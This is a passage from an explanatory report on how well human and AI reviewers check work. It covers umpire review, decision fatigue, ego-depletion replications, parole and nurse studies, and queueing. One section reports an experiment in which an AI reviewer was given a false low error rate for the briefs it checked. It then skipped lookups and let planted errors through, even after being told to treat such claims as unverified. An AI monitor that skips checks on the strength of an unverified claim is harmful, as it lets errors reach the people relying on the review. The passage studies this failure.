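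In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024), a machine checks people's decisions and may reverse them. The study is therefore evidence of how people behave when they may be overruled, not of how well they catch an AI's errors. The closest parallel is a reviewer whose approvals may be audited.

Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare umpires with and without review. They used 698 men's matches from 35 tournaments, seven of them without review. The share of balls landing within 20 mm of the line that umpires called in was 42.8% without review and 49.0% with it. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in was 8.6 percentage points higher with review, up from about 25%. The share wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower for balls up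 to 20 mm inside the line and 7.7 points lower for those 20 to 40 mm inside.

The two mistakes have different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player challenges successfully, the player usually gets the point. If the umpire wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can lead to an argument. Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires therefore moved towards the mistake that was more likely to be exposed but easier to put right. This suggests that they were trying harder to avoid awkward consequences than to avoid getting caught.

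The evidence doesn't clearly show that umpires became careless once a machine could correct them, or that they paid more attention for fear of embarrassment. For all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Review seems to have changed the umpires' threshold for calling a ball out much more than their ability to tell in from out. A company that audits its reviewers could likewise change which mistakes they make without reducing the total.

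Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and nearly all those without review took place earlier than those with it. Almog and colleagues measure the shift in errors by taking the change for balls just outside the line and subtracting the change for balls just inside it. The difference is 14.5 points in the full data, but it falls to 10.2 points and is no longer statistically significant when they compare only tournaments observed both with and without review.

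Evidence from within matches supports the same conclusion. Umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" after a challenge overturned an "out" call than after a challenge upheld one. Players choose when to challenge, so this comparison is not a clean experiment either. Almog and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of Major League Baseball's challenge system, by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues and by Kichang Lee and colleagues, which found that umpires adjusted their decisions too.

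### Estimating how much umpires cared about each mistake

In earlier versions of the paper, titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog and colleagues tried to estimate how much umpires minded each kind of error. They used a model of rational inattention, in which an umpire starts with a rough idea of how often close balls are in, decides how precise an impression of this ball to form, and makes the call with the higher expected payoff. A more precise impression takes more attention, and so more effort.

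A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and a wrong call that nobody challenges is worth 0. If a challenge overturns a wrong call, the umpire gets 1 because the right decision stands in the end, minus a penalty p for being overruled. When players successfully challenge a share η of wrong calls, a wrong call leaves the umpire worse off than a correct one by

w = 1 − η(1 − p).

If η is 25%, an umpire who does not mind being overruled (p = 0) loses only 0.75 from a wrong call, because review may correct it, and so has less reason to pay attention. An umpire with p = 2 loses 1.25 and has more reason to pay attention. The penalty can differ between wrong "out" calls and wrong "in" calls, which gives each its own weight.

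Researchers can't observe these weights, but they can infer them from the mistakes that umpires make. An umpire who especially dislikes wrong "out" calls will call a ball out only when nearly certain, so the "out" calls will be right more often. In the standard version of the model, where the cost of attention is proportional to the information gained, the ratio of the weights is

w(wrong "out") / w(wrong "in") = ln[ P(in | called in) / P(in | called out) ] / ln[ P(out | called out) / P(out | called in) ].

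Suppose that without review, 80% of "in" calls and 80% of "out" calls are correct. Both logarithms are then ln 4, so the umpire gives the two mistakes equal weight. Suppose that with review, 75% of "in" calls and 85% of "out" calls are correct. The ratio becomes ln 5 / ln 3.4, or about 1.3, so the umpire gives wrong "out" calls about 30% more weight than wrong "in" calls. From the real data, Almog and colleagues estimated that umpires gave 37% more weight to wrong "out" calls under review.

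The figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of attention. Almog and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't need this assumption. It checks only whether umpires could have done better by reversing all their "in" calls or all their "out" calls. Without review, umpires pass as long as most balls called in were in and most called out were out, so an umpire could pass while giving the calls far too little attention.

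When calls can be reviewed, the same test puts limits on the penalties. If the penalty for an overturned "in" call is 1, the penalty for an overturned "out" call could be anything from about zero to three, so umpires might barely mind being overruled on an "out" call or might mind a great deal. The 37% is calculated from the umpires' mistakes on the premise that they chose their attention optimally at the assumed cost, so it cannot also be evidence that they did. In the October 2026 version, Almog and colleagues write that they cannot use their data to distinguish embarrassment from concern for reputation, learning, or a wish to avoid contentious decisions.

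### Telling a reviewer how often the AI is wrong

The maze and tennis studies did not vary how many errors people expected. Lijo varied expected errors with AI reviewers, in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis he fixed in advance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short AI-written briefs, each containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Either all nine were right or Lijo had planted one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups.

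The prompt set a lookup at 3 minutes and an escaped error at 600 minutes. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes and was better than no check when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In a separate test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and found that one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all. The best-fitting exponential curve for these results had a search time of 3.1 lookups, or 9.3 minutes.

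With these numbers, the formula for the best checking time gives a definite prediction. The table compares it with what the reviewer did when told the true error rate. (The predictions ignore the cost of repairs.)

| Error rate | Lookups predicted by the formula | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | Checked nothing in three reviews out of four |
| 5% | 3.6 | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
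| 10% | 5.8 | Checked every line |
| 30% | 9.2 | Checked every line |

The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, as the model predicts, but instead of adjusting gradually as the formula describes, it used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews. This simple policy was nearly the best, but not quite, because a single lookup caught a third of the errors. Lijo estimates that one lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with either extreme at an error rate of 5%, and under a minute at 2%.

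Lijo then tested over-trust on 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When he told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. By the prompt's time estimates, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. These errors escaped because the reviewer was given a false rate. At 3%, the expected loss from not checking is only 18 minutes, so skipping the check was reasonable.

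Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs when Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that would have exposed the mistake, and all 16 errors that escaped in the experiment came from reviews that had not looked at such a line.

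Lijo tested a single AI model, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The prompt gave the model the costs, so when it weighed them it was partly just following instructions. At an error rate of 2%, it wrote out the cost comparison in all 20 of the reviews where it made at most one lookup. Human reviewers seldom know what a missed defect will cost, and they get bored, forget instructions and worry about what a manager will think.

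The experiment also shows how averages can mislead. At a stated error rate of 3%, the formula predicts 2.0 lookups, and the reviewer made 1.85 on average. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the formula worked well, even though the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews. Average rates of overreliance among people could hide the same pattern, with some participants checking everything and others nothing.

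### Do people stop at the right point?

People who sensibly adjust their checking to the time and effort it takes may still check too much or too little. One way to find out is to make them take longer and see whether their judgements improve. Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2024) did this in *Cognitive Load In Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*, using a simple task in which people judged whether more than half the squares in a grid were black. One group of 55 could answer at once, while another group of 60 had to wait 2.5 seconds for the answer buttons to appear. Both groups judged 80 grids.

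On the harder grids, where 45% or 55% of the squares were black, the first group was right 83.3% of the time and the second 82.6%, so the extra time brought no visible gain. The group that had to wait reported much more irritation (37 against 20 on a scale of 0 to 100). It also reported a higher workload (37 against 29), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

Shirasuna and colleagues conclude that the results fit resource-rationality better than the traditional view that more time brings more accuracy. But the traditional view also allows for the benefit of time to level off, and it may already have done so for these grids. People may also have made up their minds in the first second and then just waited, in which case they were annoyed by having to wait for the buttons rather than by having to think. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people answered these grids too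 quickly. We can't tell whether they stopped at the best moment, because nobody measured how much they valued a correct answer compared with a second of their time.

The same gap prevents the maze and tennis studies from testing whether people check optimally. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. We can't tell whether they should have accepted even fewer without knowing how much effort each maze took and what that effort was worth to them. People who simply try harder when the pay is good would produce the same result. Umpires have almost no choice about how long to look at a ball, so their calls can't test a formula for checking time.

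Testing the formula for V* on people would take an experiment much like Lijo's. Researchers would first measure the search time by giving reviewers fixed amounts of time to find known defects. They would then set a price for each minute and each escaped defect, tell reviewers the true defect rate, and record how long each person checked. If people followed the formula, each tenfold increase in the defect rate would add the same number of minutes to an individual's checking. The studies of people make longer checking at higher defect rates plausible, but none tested it.

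## The view that reviewers wear out, and the replication record

In the checking model, a tired reviewer misses more errors, either because they search more slowly or because the effort feels harder. This will seem plausible to anyone who has read documents for eight hours, and many studies seem to support it. But research on tiredness also includes one of psychology's best-known failures to replicate, and how well the evidence holds up depends on the kind of tiredness a study measured.

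Suppose Priya, who reviews refunds proposed by an AI agent, approves a fraudulent one at four in the afternoon. She may have slept badly (sleep loss), been reading since lunch without a break (time on task), already ruled on 200 refunds that day (number of decisions), or spent the morning staying polite to angry callers, which takes self-control but involves no reviewing (prior self-control). These conditions often occur together, so a study that records only the time of an approval cannot separate them. But they have different remedies, so a coffee break will not make up for a week of short nights, and a cap on the number of refunds will do little if the problem is three hours at a screen without a break.

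### Sleep loss and long watches

The evidence is strongest for sleep loss. Julian Lim and David Dinges (2010) combined the results of 70 articles on people who had stayed awake for up to two days. Simple attention suffered most. Lapses, such as failing to respond promptly to a light, increased by 0.78 standard deviations, while accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) found that the effects of short nights accumulate. After two weeks, healthy adults limited to six hours or less in bed each night performed as badly as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose little after the first few days, so a reviewer who has slept badly all week may feel fit to work.

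The classic evidence on time on task comes from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully keep watch for submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a dial on which a pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour, and observers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

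Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Many laboratories have reproduced it, but its cause is less certain. An observer who sees few signals may come to expect few and demand more evidence before reporting one, much as a run of sound outputs can make a reviewer trust an AI more. In signal detection theory, demanding more evidence raises the threshold c but does not change sensitivity d′. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) compared the beginning and end of a visual monitoring task in 99 young adults. By the end, participants had a stricter threshold, poorer sensitivity and more frequent lapses in which they responded as if they had not been looking.

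Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. Observers who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their performance, and so did observers who were told after each signal whether they had caught it. A telephone message asking them to do better helped for a while. Rest could restore a lost capacity, but a telephone message can only change how hard someone tries.

The vigilance decrement applies most directly to people who monitor an AI agent's actions as they happen, and less directly to those who check finished work at their own pace. A double jump on a dial lasts only a moment, so an observer whose mind wanders misses it for good, but a reviewer who notices that they haven't taken in a paragraph can reread it.

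### A store that runs down, or a signal to stop

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, while others had to eat radishes instead. The students then attempted puzzles that had no solution. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who had eaten biscuits after about 19. Baumeister argued that resisting the biscuits had used up some of a limited resource that people need for any act of self-control. This theory is called ego depletion. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* compares the resource to a muscle that tires with use.

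If the theory is right, being polite all morning should make Priya a worse reviewer in the afternoon, even if she has had lunch and the two jobs have nothing in common. If making decisions also draws on the store, each refund she rules on should leave less for the next. This extension led to the idea of decision fatigue, a decline in the effort or quality of decisions after many earlier ones.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a different account in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013). Some mental abilities, such as holding several facts in mind, can serve only one task at a time, so a reviewer using them on a refund can't use them for anything else. On this account, the unpleasant feeling of effort is an estimate of the value of the alternative task, not a sign that a mental resource has run out. The feeling grows when the current task brings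 little benefit or a more attractive one is available, and it motivates the person to switch.

This alternative value is the λ in Lieder and Griffiths' formula. If Kurzban and colleagues are right, much of what looks like wearing out is reviewers checking only as much as is worthwhile, and that amount changes during the day with the value of their other uses of attention.

The two accounts imply different effects of giving people a good reason to concentrate. If fatigue means that a store of mental energy has run down, a bonus can at best make people draw on what is left, whereas if fatigue is a signal about the value of doing something else, a large enough bonus should restore performance at once. Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva (2003) found that people who had just exercised self-control did about as well as others on a second task when they had a strong reason to try, such as payment.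 Their result and Mackworth's telephone message favour the signal account, but the experiments were small and predate stricter tests of ego depletion.

Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, interviewed 19 doctors, whose descriptions fit both views. One said that when she was exhausted she judged the urgency of practical tasks differently, which sounds like a change in how much effort seemed worthwhile. Another thought she had a certain number of decisions in her each day and then could not go on. Many said that fatigue hardly affected emergencies, where they had to act and could follow well-rehearsed routines. People cannot directly observe why they are tired, so interviews like these cannot show which view is right.

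The opportunity-cost account is hard to refute because nobody can observe the value of a person's next best activity. If a bonus fails to restore performance, a defender can always reply that the bonus was too small. The account also cannot explain every kind of fatigue. Drivers fall asleep at the wheel even though no other use of their attention could be worth more to them.

### Testing ego depletion in many laboratories

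In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of ego depletion from 83 studies. In a typical test, one group did a task that required self-control while another did an easier version. Both groups then did a second, unrelated task that also required self-control. On average, people who had started with the harder version did 0.62 standard deviations worse on the second task (d = 0.62).

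Evan Carter and Michael McCullough (2014) noticed that the smaller studies in this collection reported larger effects. That pattern appears when researchers publish the small studies that happen to find an effect and leave the others unpublished. After correcting for it, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. But such corrections involve guesses about the unpublished studies, so only new data could show whether the effect was real.

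In 2016, Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis published a joint test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. All the laboratories followed one procedure and fixed their analysis in advance. Words appeared on a screen, and participants in the easy condition pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter "e". Those in the hard condition had to refrain from pressing it if another vowel was next to the "e" or one letter away. Everyone then had to identify which of three digits differed from the other two, ignoring its position. The effect of the hard condition on this second task was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

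Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, a psychologist who had worked with him on the theory, objected that the procedure had not depleted anyone. In earlier versions of the letter task, participants first crossed out every "e" on a page until this became a habit, and then had to resist it. The computer version left out the first stage, so participants had no habit to resist. But participants in the hard condition had rated their task as more difficult and effortful than the others rated theirs.

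The judgment here depends on what counts as a sign of depletion. The 23 laboratories tested the theory fairly if people's reports of effort are good evidence that a task uses self-control. But if the only acceptable sign is worse performance afterwards, no failed replication could count against the theory. Supporters could avoid this problem by naming suitable tasks before seeing results.

Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures intended to strain self-control. The planned analysis gave d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.3. When the researchers included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant. The effect was also larger among people who reported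 more fatigue.

In the same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues reported a test in 12 laboratories with 1,775 participants. Participants first did a demanding task, naming the colour a word was printed in when the word named a different colour. They then had to look away from an object that suddenly appeared. This time the effect was significant, at d = 0.10, and it rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded participants who might have been responding at random.

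| Evidence | Participants or tests | Effect (d) | Chance that a random person from the harder condition does worse than one from the easier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2010 (earlier studies combined) | 198 tests | 0.62 | 67% |
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016 | 2,141 people | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 3,531 people | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,775 people | 0.10 | 53% |

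(The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, it would be 50%.)

These results are compatible with a small effect that appears with some tasks and not others, but not with the effect that made the theory famous. Decisions about whom to exclude changed the estimates by 0.02 in one project and 0.06 in the other, which is a large part of the effect. A manager has little reason to keep Priya off the telephones in the morning to improve her work on refunds in the afternoon.

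Most of the tasks in these experiments also took only minutes, so the fact that they did not wear people out is weak evidence about the effects of a full day of review. To study full days, researchers have turned to records of people at work.

### The parole judges

The best-known field study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pessoa, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break.

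Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated rulings wears judges down until they choose the easier option, which is to leave the prisoner's situation as it is. They cited earlier experiments on repeated choices, including one in which German car buyers accepted more of the manufacturer's default options later in a long series of decisions. Favourable rulings seemed to take more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

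The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the number of decisions from that of time on task. When they included both cases heard and minutes elapsed in one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. But the two were closely correlated (0.72), so the data provide little evidence about which one matters. The breaks also provided food, rest and perhaps a better mood all at once.

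The curve shows tiredness only if similar cases appear early and late in a session, and Danziger and colleagues argued that they did. Cases came up roughly in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. They found no sign that anyone had ordered the cases by severity of crime, time served or number of previous prison terms. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Jeffrey Rachlinski, a Cornell University researcher who studies judges, found the result too neat to be plausible and suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising. Jonathan Levav, one of the researchers, replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

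Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) made their own enquiries and got a different answer. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within each session. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Favourable rulings could therefore become rarer during a session because the later cases were weaker, even if the judges never tired. They also criticised the study for counting postponed decisions as refusals. By Danziger and colleagues' own figures, postponements made up 48% of the refusals.

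In their published reply, Danziger and colleagues said that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one did not, these success rates would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, much less than the fall from 65% to nearly zero. The order of cases can therefore explain some of the fall, but representation alone cannot explain all of it.

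Andreas Glöckner (2016) identified another possible cause, which is how judges plan their sessions. Suppose a judge grants a constant share of requests all day, and a favourable ruling takes seven minutes while an unfavourable one takes five. With six minutes left before lunch, the judge takes the next case only if it looks short. Every ruling in that slot is a refusal, and any promising case that was postponed is heard first after lunch. In Glöckner's simulations, a judge with this little foresight and no tiredness produced a decline about as large as the observed one. A detail of the original analysis exaggerated the decline further.

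Glöckner's explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long a case will take. According to Danziger and colleagues, a clerk gave them the details only when the prisoner appeared. The judges could have guessed the length from the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer, but nobody has shown that they did. The simulation therefore shows only that the curve could arise without fatigue.

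Tiredness may still explain part of the decline, but neither the study nor later research on courts gives a usable estimate of how much. The later research includes an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and published studies on both sides.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

A better test would give the same cases to tired and rested people. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, came close to this with data from a Swedish medical helpline, where calls reach nurses in an essentially random order. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The study was a registered report, so the journal approved the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data.

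Andersson and colleagues treated fatigue as increasing the effort needed to take in information. A tired nurse should gather less of it and rely more on what she already expects. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own usual rating for the caller's type of complaint. They also predicted higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to be seen is a safe choice when a nurse has not asked enough questions to rule out something serious.

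An earlier draft made more predictions, some of which contradicted each other. Julia Allan, a psychologist who has published evidence for decision fatigue in nurses and doctors, pointed this out in comments included in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*. The draft predicted that tired nurses would move both towards their usual rating and towards the extremes, and that their calls would become both shorter and longer, so almost any result could have counted as support. The researchers dropped or narrowed these predictions before they saw the new data.

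Two comparisons involved similar calls but different amounts of fatigue. The first was between nurses on the morning and afternoon shifts, which overlap in the afternoon and take calls from the same queue. During the overlap, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken 4. The second was between calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, during busy periods with at least five calls both before and after the break.

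| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of greater fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Usual rating | 6,158 | Odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.015 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | 9,648 | +0.050 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.102) | 0.045 |
| Before break against after | Usual rating | 2,779 | Odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 0.038 |
| Before break against after | Urgency | 3,794 | −0.041 standard deviations (−0.103 to 0.020) | 0.021 |

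The Bayes factor measures how well the fatigue hypothesis predicted the data compared with the hypothesis of no effect. A value of 0.045 means the data were about 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had an effect in the predicted direction. Andersson and colleagues had decided in advance that factors this low would count against decision fatigue, and all four tests counted against it. They concluded that they had "looked long and hard for decision fatigue but couldn't find it".

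The Bayes factors make the result look more decisive than it is. Their size depends on how large an effect is assumed under the fatigue hypothesis. The stated analysis allowed for a very wide range, with a standard deviation of 10 for the change in urgency, although the ratings run only from 0 to 4. Under that assumption, a small observed effect counts against the fatigue hypothesis. If the assumed effects are instead around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study set out to detect, the Bayes factor for urgency at the end of a shift is roughly 1.4, which favours neither side.

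The intervals do not have this problem, and they rule out an effect of 0.2 on urgency in both comparisons. That is half the size of the effect in an earlier study of orthopaedic surgeons. Emil Persson led that study and co-wrote the nurse study. The intervals do not rule out a small effect. The best estimate is equivalent to nurses at the end of a shift rating one call in fourteen one level higher than fresh nurses would, and the top of the interval is equivalent to one call in seven.

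The study also does not measure mistakes, because nobody knows which rating was right for each call. The data can therefore show a shift in the nurses' threshold but not a loss of sensitivity. If tired nurses overrated some callers and underrated as many others by the same amount, their average urgency rating would stay the same while their judgement got worse. The nurses worked with software that guides them through a caller's symptoms, which may have protected them from the effects of fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it. The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and did not ask the nurses how tired they felt.

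Call times give no clear sign that fatigue slows searching or makes effort more burdensome, though they might have helped to distinguish the two. Calls lasted 7.6 minutes on average. They were about 15 seconds shorter at the end of a shift than at the start, but about 16 seconds longer before a break than after it.

Andersson and colleagues show in a supplement that people call about different complaints at different hours, and some complaints, such as chest pain, are more urgent than others, such as a sore throat, regardless of which nurse answers. This makes time of day a poor measure of the nurses' fatigue, though many other researchers have used it. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. If the study had measured fatigue by time of day, these figures would have appeared to show the effect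 the researchers were looking for.

Allan also reviewed the finished paper. She judged the conclusions justified, but asked why the number of calls a nurse had taken should have the same problem as the time of day, given that shifts start at such different times. The published paper concedes that staggered starts might have helped, though possibly not enough. Allan also argued that employers still have a problem to solve even if boredom or low motivation explains why decisions change over a day. The same is true of AI review, because bored reviewers miss defects too.

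### Why counting significant results is not enough

Many other studies of medical decisions have reported signs of fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, screened 14,740 records and found 82 relevant studies, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests of decision fatigue, 45% gave significant evidence for it. The team, which included Allan, also found that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it inadequately.

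If fatigue never mattered and every test were sound, about 5% of results would be significant by chance, so 45% needs an explanation. But very different situations could each produce about 45 significant results in 100 tests. Fatigue might affect decisions in all 100, with studies so small that each test has only a 45% chance of detecting it. It might affect decisions in half of them, with an 85% chance of detection in each, which gives about 43 correct detections and two or three false alarms. Or it might affect none, while in 42 tests the mix of patients changes during the day in a way that looks like fatigue, and about three of the other 58 are significant by chance.

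A count also gives a study of 50 patients the same weight as one of 50,000, and cannot include unpublished results. *Does decision fatigue impact on surgical outcomes?* has the same problem. It found six studies that reported an effect on surgeons' work, two that reported none and one with mixed results. The two that reported none may have missed an effect if their samples were small, and in a very large sample even a trivial difference in the mix of patients will be statistically significant.

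*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on that mix. The researchers examined 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian family doctors, using each consultation's place in the day as the measure of fatigue. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that take some explaining. The table gives the change in the odds of a prescription after 15 more consultations.

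| Drug | Prediction | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | More | +8.7% |
| Opioids | More | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | More | −6.3% |
| Statins (for cholesterol) | Fewer | −21.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fewer | −25.0% |

Three of the five predictions came true, and those three results also appeared in data from an earlier period. The unexpected fall in benzodiazepines did not appear in the earlier data. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for why the patients had come. Someone with a sudden infection may get whatever slot is left at the end of the day, while someone due for a routine check may book an early one. Allan has argued that people who need statins have no obvious reason to come at particular times. But doctors do not see patients in random order, so the lack of an obvious reason does little to rule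 out differences between early and late patients.

Researchers can also decide after the fact which change counts as fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers two million consultations in Israeli military clinics. Between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., the share of visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and the share that ended in referral to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues attribute both changes to fatigue. Antibiotic prescribing for colds and similar infections, which they had chosen because earlier research found it sensitive to fatigue, showed no consistent trend. Soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic first thing, which would explain the fall in sick leave without any change in the doctors.

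Two studies of helpline nurses also disagree. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) modelled about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses in Scotland, who became more likely to make cautious referrals the longer they had gone without a break. The Swedish nurses showed no such trend before their breaks. The services differ, so both results could be right, but the Swedish researchers had committed to a prediction and a method in advance.

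Unlike decisions about prescriptions, referrals and parole, forecasts can be checked against a correct answer. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. This drop in accuracy is more relevant to reviewers' work than a change in prescribing rates. However, the analysts could choose which company to deal with first, so the later forecasts may have been harder or less important to them.

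Even a perfect correlation between reviewers' performance and the order of cases wouldn't show whether the number of decisions or the hours worked caused the decline. Researchers can separate the two only if some people make many decisions in a short time and others make few in a long time. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* attempts something like this by counting doctors' decisions and measuring their sleepiness separately, but it followed only five doctors, over 38 shifts. For AI review, researchers could assign some people a hundred short outputs and others ten long ones for the same two hours, then give both groups the same outputs with planted defects.

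### How well the evidence supports each kind of tiredness

The grades below give most weight to experiments that changed one thing at a time and that other laboratories have repeated. Studies of work records count for less unless tired and rested people received similar cases. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing AI output.

| Kind of tiredness | Well supported | Weak | Failed |
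|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | More lapses of attention, which build up over a series of short nights | Less accurate reasoning | The assumption that people can tell how impaired they are |
| Time on task | More missed signals during unbroken monitoring for rare events, with recovery after rest | Worse professional judgement over a working day | A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in nurses' urgency ratings late in a shift or before a break |
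| Number of decisions | No effect separate from hours worked and the mix of cases | Changes in prescribing and less accurate forecasts later in a sequence | The parole curve as a measure of how much deciding wears people out |
| Prior self-control | A feeling of greater effort during demanding tasks | A small effect on the next task, of about 0.1 standard deviations | The effect of 0.62 standard deviations in the early studies |

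## The view that time, workload and difficulty set the limit

A reviewer who is well rested, cares about the result and expects many defects will still miss some if they have only three minutes per output, or if finding a defect takes an expert an hour. A bonus or more rest wouldn't change that. This explanation is hard to test on its own, because people who are short of time may also get tired or decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort.

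### How a queue builds up

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) treat a team that works with AI as a queue. Tasks arrive at random, and the team has a fixed supply of attention. Drafting an answer with AI takes almost no effort, but someone then has to review the draft. If the reviewer misses an error, the task comes back for repair, which takes more of the team's attention.

How long tasks wait depends on utilisation (ρ), the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. Suppose tasks arrive independently of one another and the team handles them one at a time, taking S minutes on average. A new task has to wait for the task in progress and for everything already in the queue. The team is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, and the task in progress then has S(1 + v)/2 minutes left on average. Here v measures how much tasks vary in length (the variance divided by the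 square of the mean). Variation lengthens the wait because a new task is more likely to arrive in the middle of a long job than a short one. If the average wait is W, the queue holds the tasks that arrived in the last W minutes, and these will take ρW minutes. So W = ρW + ρS(1 + v)/2, which gives

W = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v)/2] × S.

For example, if a review takes 6 minutes on average and v is 1, the waits are as follows.

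| Utilisation | Outputs arriving per hour | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 24 |
| 90% | 9 | 54 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 114 |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95% adds only three outputs every two hours but makes the average wait nearly five times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Waits are also longer when work arrives in bursts, as it might when several AI agents finish at once.

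Errors that escape review make tasks vary more in length. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, with little variation. With AI, the review takes 30 minutes, but in 15% of drafts an error escapes and takes about 140 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, while v, which measures the variation, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive more often than about every 79 minutes, because the team is then so busy that the lower average matters more than the variation.

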